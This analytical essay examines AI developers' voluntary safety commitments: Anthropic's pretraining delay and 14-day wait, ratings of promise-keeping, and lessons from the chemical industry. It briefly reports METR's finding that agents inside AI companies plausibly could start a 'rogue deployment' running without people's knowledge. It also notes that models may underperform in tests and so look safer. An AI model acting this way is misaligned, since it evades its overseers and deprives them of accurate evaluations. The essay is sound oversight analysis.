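On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model and had taken several other steps. Amodei called them "voluntary and unilateral" and said the company hoped to formalize them over time. The RSP probably did not require the delay, because its competitor conditions apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors are careful. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

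The essay describes separate measures by Anthropic, though some headlines said that the company had paused the release of its next model. Anthropic had postponed pretraining a model that did not yet exist, and had also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, this pause had already delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

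| Measure | What would end it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security | Almost nothing without its computing records |
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | Its misuse filters reach the standard it believes more capable models require | Whether a new model goes on sale, but not how good the filters are |
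| Move staff from building models to safety and security | No date, since the moves already made are indefinite | Very little without staff records |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | The 14 days pass, or Anthropic ends the experiment | Almost nothing without records of how staff use the model |

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical employees and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They came from the teams that build its models, so the moves should slow model development as well as speed up safety work.

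The 14-day wait is the closest of the four to a pause clause. Under the terms quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the wait begins "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", and during it Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. These terms leave two gaps. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and the quoted terms do not mention versions still in training. The second gap matters in practice because Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview. A better clause would start the wait when anyone outside the testing team first uses any version of the model.

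Outside evaluators with access to the company could check much of this. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic was opening its safety practices to them, and Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as organizations with "employee-like access". They could compare the original training schedule with the computing records and report whether the training run was actually rescheduled, though the public would benefit only if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

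In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027, to publish a policy framework on slowing AI development. The framework will offer options to policymakers but will not bind Anthropic to any particular pace. Anthropic can also meet the goal by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal. The roadmap also says it is plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic may therefore be deciding whether to resume pretraining just as the risk it worries about most arrives.

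### How much difference six weeks makes

In the essay, as StanislavKrym quotes it, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are close to one another and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, six weeks would be almost half of that lead.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reached a very different result. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the 42-day pause in pretraining (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

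The estimate is so low mainly because the forecasting model assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues. Staff can keep looking for better training methods and apply them when the run begins in January, so the delayed AI model may start from a better position than it would have in November. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay. The forecast also concerns technology that nobody has built, and its medians come from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

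Amodei's figure is about Anthropic's place in the race and Lifland's is about when dangerous AI arrives, but the two are connected. If Anthropic's researchers can make up most of the lost time, the company loses much less than six weeks of its lead. Moving more than 100 people away from model-building might also slow the rest of the company's research, and Amodei's description is most accurate if it does.

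Neither figure measures what the delay was supposed to achieve. Anthropic said it needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. If thieves would have stolen the weights under December's security but would fail under January's, the delay was worthwhile even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only two days. To judge that, an outsider would need to know which threats Anthropic could not protect against in November but can when training starts.

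The 14-day wait could slow AI progress more, because it would apply to each new frontier model. Lifland's group predicts that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the median delay would be about two weeks for full automation of AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Häggström, a critic of the company, finds even this absurdly small. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. For illustration, he assumes six generations of models, which would add up to only 84 days of waiting.

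### Other reasons to hold back

Anthropic said that the delay was for safety and that no incident had prompted it. It may also have had other motives, and knowing them would help predict whether it would hold back again.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning it announced that it was delaying the training of its latest model, having dipped below the offering price of $83 a week earlier, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The company had gone public on November 19, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have concluded that a company able to wait must be ahead, or they may have liked something else in the essay accompanying the announcement. They may also have been reacting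 to rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking, which had spread over the weekend but which the company had not confirmed. Anthropic made its decision before it knew how the market would react, so the rise does not show why it delayed the model. But the rise does suggest that investors did not expect the delay to cost much, which weakens the excuse that shareholders would punish any company that paused.

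Trent argued in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (September 2026) that Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development protects Anthropic's position against competitors. A wish to protect that position does not easily explain a delay that binds only Anthropic and gives its rivals six weeks to catch up.

*Limited computing power.* One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and needed its chips for their later training. If so, January might have been the natural time to start the next run anyway. This is a guess that no public evidence supports or rules out. Anthropic could settle the matter by letting its evaluators publish the original start date. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it, which is somewhat reassuring if enough employees know the schedule.

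Anthropic's reputation was under attack from former allies. Days before the stock market debut, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, Nolan reported. Anthropic also recruits people who care about safety, so their opinion of the company has commercial value.

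A company that expects new rules may want to adopt mild ones first and offer them as a model. Johnson notes that the Democrats had just won control of the House and that their leader had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. Amodei openly described the measures as demonstrating Anthropic's belief in the principles it wants Congress to adopt.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act. The evidence of sincerity is strongest for Mythos Preview, a finished product that Anthropic kept from most customers because of a danger that software makers could confirm by checking the flaws the model found. It is weakest for the training delay, because only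 Anthropic knows what it would otherwise have done. Concern about reputation and expected regulation may well have contributed to the November measures, and both motives would weaken if public attention moved elsewhere.

### Discretion and rules compared

In April, Anthropic could act faster at its own discretion than by amending its policy, which did not cover the danger. The previous rewrite had taken about a year, so an amendment would have come too late. A broader rule could have let the company act just as quickly if it had applied to any severe danger the company discovered, not only to listed ones. Discretion also lets a company resume quickly, as Anthropic did in June, but that is an advantage only if it was right to resume.

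Anthropic also needed flexibility to decide who should have Mythos Preview. It started with about 50 organizations, added 150, and by October had a program with three levels of access for security professionals. Nobody could have written that plan in 2023, but a clause can require the company to withhold general release until the safeguards pass a test and still leave it free to choose partners in the meantime.

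Rules seem better at making a company prepare. In November, Anthropic found that its biological filters were not good enough for its new models and had to delay launches. That was the right response, but a firm rule might have led it to improve the filters sooner. Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a commitment can make a company prepare without being ironclad, as long as the company would be embarrassed to fall short of it.

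When Anthropic withdrew its general pause commitment in February, thezvi worried that the company would no longer maintain the practical ability to pause and might not consider pausing at all. The November delay shows that Anthropic could still postpone a large training run and was willing to. But postponing a run that has not begun is easier than stopping one halfway or withdrawing a product that customers depend on.

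The biggest weakness of discretion is that others cannot plan around it. A hospital could not have known in April that a model in the same class as Mythos Preview would be on general sale nine weeks later. A rival that would pause if Anthropic did cannot count on a delay that ends when Anthropic is satisfied. An employee who thinks the company is resuming too early has no written rule to cite. A rule would help all three, even if it allowed the company to resume fairly soon.

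These cases show that a developer can hold back without a binding promise when its leaders want to. A binding promise is meant for when they don't want to, and these cases cannot show what happens then, because a company rarely announces that it considered a pause and decided against one.

A developer can keep most of the benefits of discretion by deciding freely when to pause and then binding itself for as long as the pause lasts. Anthropic could have announced in November that it would not start pretraining until its embedded evaluators had confirmed a list of security improvements, and that it would give two weeks' public notice before starting. It would still have chosen the time and the reason for the delay, but outsiders would have known what had to happen before the delay could end.

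## Measuring whether companies keep their promises

The restraint over Mythos Preview and Astra drew attention partly because it was unusual. To learn how AI companies normally treat their promises, researchers have to check many companies' promises by the same method. Several groups have tried, but they measured different things.

Anyone can check whether a company that promised to manage catastrophic risk has published a framework for doing so. Checking whether it followed the framework's procedures, such as running every test on time, usually requires internal records. Showing that the framework changed a release also requires estimating what the company would have done without it.

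### The White House commitments

The largest study of promise-keeping, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 companies that made those commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024.

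The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on the wording of the commitments. One is whether the company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. A company scored 1 if its own published material showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and counted nothing published after December 31, 2024. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

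The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple had the lowest, at 13%. The averages varied even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing by red teams | 35% |
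| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The abstract gives 17% for protecting weights instead of 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100% in the table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may guard its weights well without disclosing how. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Wang and colleagues respond that for each weight-security indicator, at least one company had publicly disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

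High scores can mislead too. Several companies got full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. For instance, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

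The study is therefore good evidence of how much companies disclosed about their commitments, but weaker evidence of how well they kept them. It can't show whether a pause clause works, because none of its 30 indicators covers pausing.

### The Seoul deadline

The companies that made the Seoul promise in May 2024 also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. This is easier to check, because it has a date and a document. Three of the 16 original signatories already had detailed policies when they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The results for all 16 were mixed:

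| Result | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft by the deadline and a full version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published something narrower or different | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework that METR could list | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

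IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the four companies that made the promise later, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but 01.AI and Minimax did not. In total, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one.

The Midas Project judged the companies more strictly, because it also checked whether each framework contained everything the company had promised. According to a press release carried by EIN Presswire (2025), it found that ten of the original 16 companies fell short on at least one component, and its highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic. Nine companies had published on time, so at least three of them must have left something out. The Midas Project named Meta among those that fell short.

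Even so, the deadline probably led some companies to write frameworks, since Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit. It helped that the promise had a fixed date and that anybody could see who had missed it. But no government penalized the companies that published nothing, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish full frameworks.

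### After the framework is published

The clearest example of a company breaking a rule it published is xAI. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the company's February 2025 draft safety policy was largely placeholders, and that xAI missed its own May 10 deadline for finishing it. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the Midas Project's work, the final version had an unusually precise rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK.

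A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for programming. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as programming models often do. xAI could also have written an exception for such models into the rule a week earlier. Because the limit was a precise number, outsiders could at least see the conflict at once.

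Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and made it available to free users within days, without publishing a model card (a report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests). In early April, Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it contained too little about dangerous capabilities.

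In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping that promise and its other public commitments, and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, rigorously checked its models.

Google's reply is hard to refute from the Seoul text alone, which calls for public transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. Google's argument that the release was experimental is weaker. In 2023 it had promised the White House reports on all significant new public releases, and a model that anyone can use for free is public even if Google calls it experimental. Because of the delay, people used the model for weeks before outsiders could examine its test results. The evidence supports a complaint about late disclosure, but it doesn't show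 that Google skipped a test or released an unsafe model, and it doesn't settle whether Google followed its own framework.

A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google upgraded Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The upgraded mode scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on one reasoning test. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that Google had run further tests and found the upgrade safe to launch. Google may well have followed its procedures, but the public had no evidence of this beyond the company's own statements.

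### Promises that only insiders can check

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new team, which had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

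These accounts are good evidence that the team got less than it expected, though OpenAI's computing records would be better. The 20% pledge didn't specify when the team would get the computing power or what share of OpenAI's later total it would be. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. It then owed the team 20 units, which it could have delivered mostly in the fourth year. If it had acquired 1,000 units by then, those 20 would be only 2% of the total. A promise about resources needs a yearly minimum and somebody outside the team's management who can check how much the team receives.

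Anthropic has published a list of its own failures. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported four departures from the letter of the policy. One was the set of evaluations it finished three days late. The others were about how it tested its models:

- It replaced the tests of autonomous ability named in the policy without first amending the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required.
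- Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish a safety margin that the policy mentioned. The margin was supposed to catch a dangerous model early, even if effective computing power grew sixfold between tests.

Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. The weak testing methods seem the most serious, because a model that underperforms in a test can look safer than it is, and then no safeguard applies. Anthropic thought this unlikely and began tracking such gaps. In the other three cases, it changed or clarified the policy, partly because it had concluded it needed more flexibility.

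Anthropic chose what went into the list, so readers can't tell whether it is complete. But it covers whether staff followed the procedures, which outsiders can rarely observe. A company that admits to four small lapses can look worse than a rival that admits to none because it never checked, so raters should take care not to reward companies for failing to check.

### Comparative ratings

The newest broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to June 3. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute's two-page summary gives these results, among others:

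| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework, only months after withdrawing its pause commitment. The grade compares the nine companies' current frameworks with an ideal and with one another, so a high grade does not show that a company kept its earlier promises.

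The grades also depend on how much weight each reviewer chose to give the evidence. The institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that they were split. An earlier edition had 33 indicators, so a change in a company's grade may partly reflect a change in the indicators.

Two other groups focused on the texts of the frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists which elements appear in the 12 published frameworks. Nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI, for example, have conditions for halting deployment but not development. This is the most direct count of pause clauses, but it treats strong and weak ones alike, and even includes Google DeepMind's statement that it "may" put development on hold. It also uses version 2.2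 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure strength as well. They scored the same 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and marked them down for phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, again for version 2.2, and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

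The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A more useful benchmark is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. That is three times the median, so most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal using provisions that already exist. It is less clear whether they could do so without falling behind rivals.

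Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's score will be too low if it has good practices but a document with little detail, and too high if it ignores a detailed document. They also disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that ranked third.

Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, 21% to 20%, but well below it in the Future of Life Institute's index. Meta's framework has more definite commitments, while the index also covers areas such as research and transparency. The study of the texts is therefore more useful for judging a pause clause, though the index may be more useful for choosing an employer.

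None of these ratings measures whether a promise changed a release:

| Evidence | Publishing a framework | Following it | Changing a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues on the White House commitments | Not the subject | Partly, from companies' own public accounts | No |
| Counts of who met the Seoul deadline | Yes | No | No |
| METR and Stelling and colleagues | Yes, including the contents | No | No |
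| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Partly, from public evidence and a survey | No |
| Anthropic's 2024 list | Not the subject | Yes, by its own account | No |

Better access helps with the middle column. Between March and June 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. A rating based on public documents could not have established that. METR assessed danger rather than compliance, but evaluators with similar access could compare a company's test records with its framework.

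### The chemical industry's experience

Researchers have measured the effect of voluntary promises more rigorously in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association responded in the late 1980s with a program called Responsible Care, which required members to commit to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. In the program's early years, nobody outside the industry checked whether members complied, and the association did not expel those that failed to.

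In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether companies in the program improved their environmental performance faster than those outside it. US law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year, whether or not their owners had joined. King and Lenox used these reports for 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

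King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, so a member could truthfully report progress that the program had not caused. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join for the reputation and change little.

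In two later papers, both from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that Responsible Care raised toxic pollution at members' plants by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program, but reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion immediately embarrasses the company and its whole industry, while routine pollution attracts less attention. If so, voluntary promises may work better against disasters that people would quickly trace to a particular developer than against slower or less visible harms.

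The chemical industry and AI are most alike in their incentives. AI safety frameworks also began as voluntary promises without penalties, and a company can use one to reassure the public whether or not the framework changes what the company does. The chemical studies are therefore a good reason not to treat signing as evidence of improvement. They are a much weaker reason to predict that AI frameworks will fail in the same way, because the few frontier companies watch one another more closely than hundreds of chemical manufacturers could, and some of their frameworks now have a little legal force.

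The methods are harder to transfer. Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74% on the White House commitments, while the other companies averaged 41%. This gap doesn't show that membership makes companies keep their promises. The members were six of the largest AI developers, which could afford more safety work and published more about it, and nobody had scored them before they joined. King and Lenox could check whether companies improved after joining because they had years of figures for both members and nonmembers.

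A similar study of AI would need a measure that every developer has to report, such as how often outside testers get past its filters, with data from before and after the developer adopted a pause clause. California now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but that rule took effect only in January 2026, more than two years after Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks. The study would also need comparable developers without a pause clause, and there are few at the frontier. Even then, a developer without a clause might copy safeguards from one that had promised them, which would make the promise look less effective than it was.
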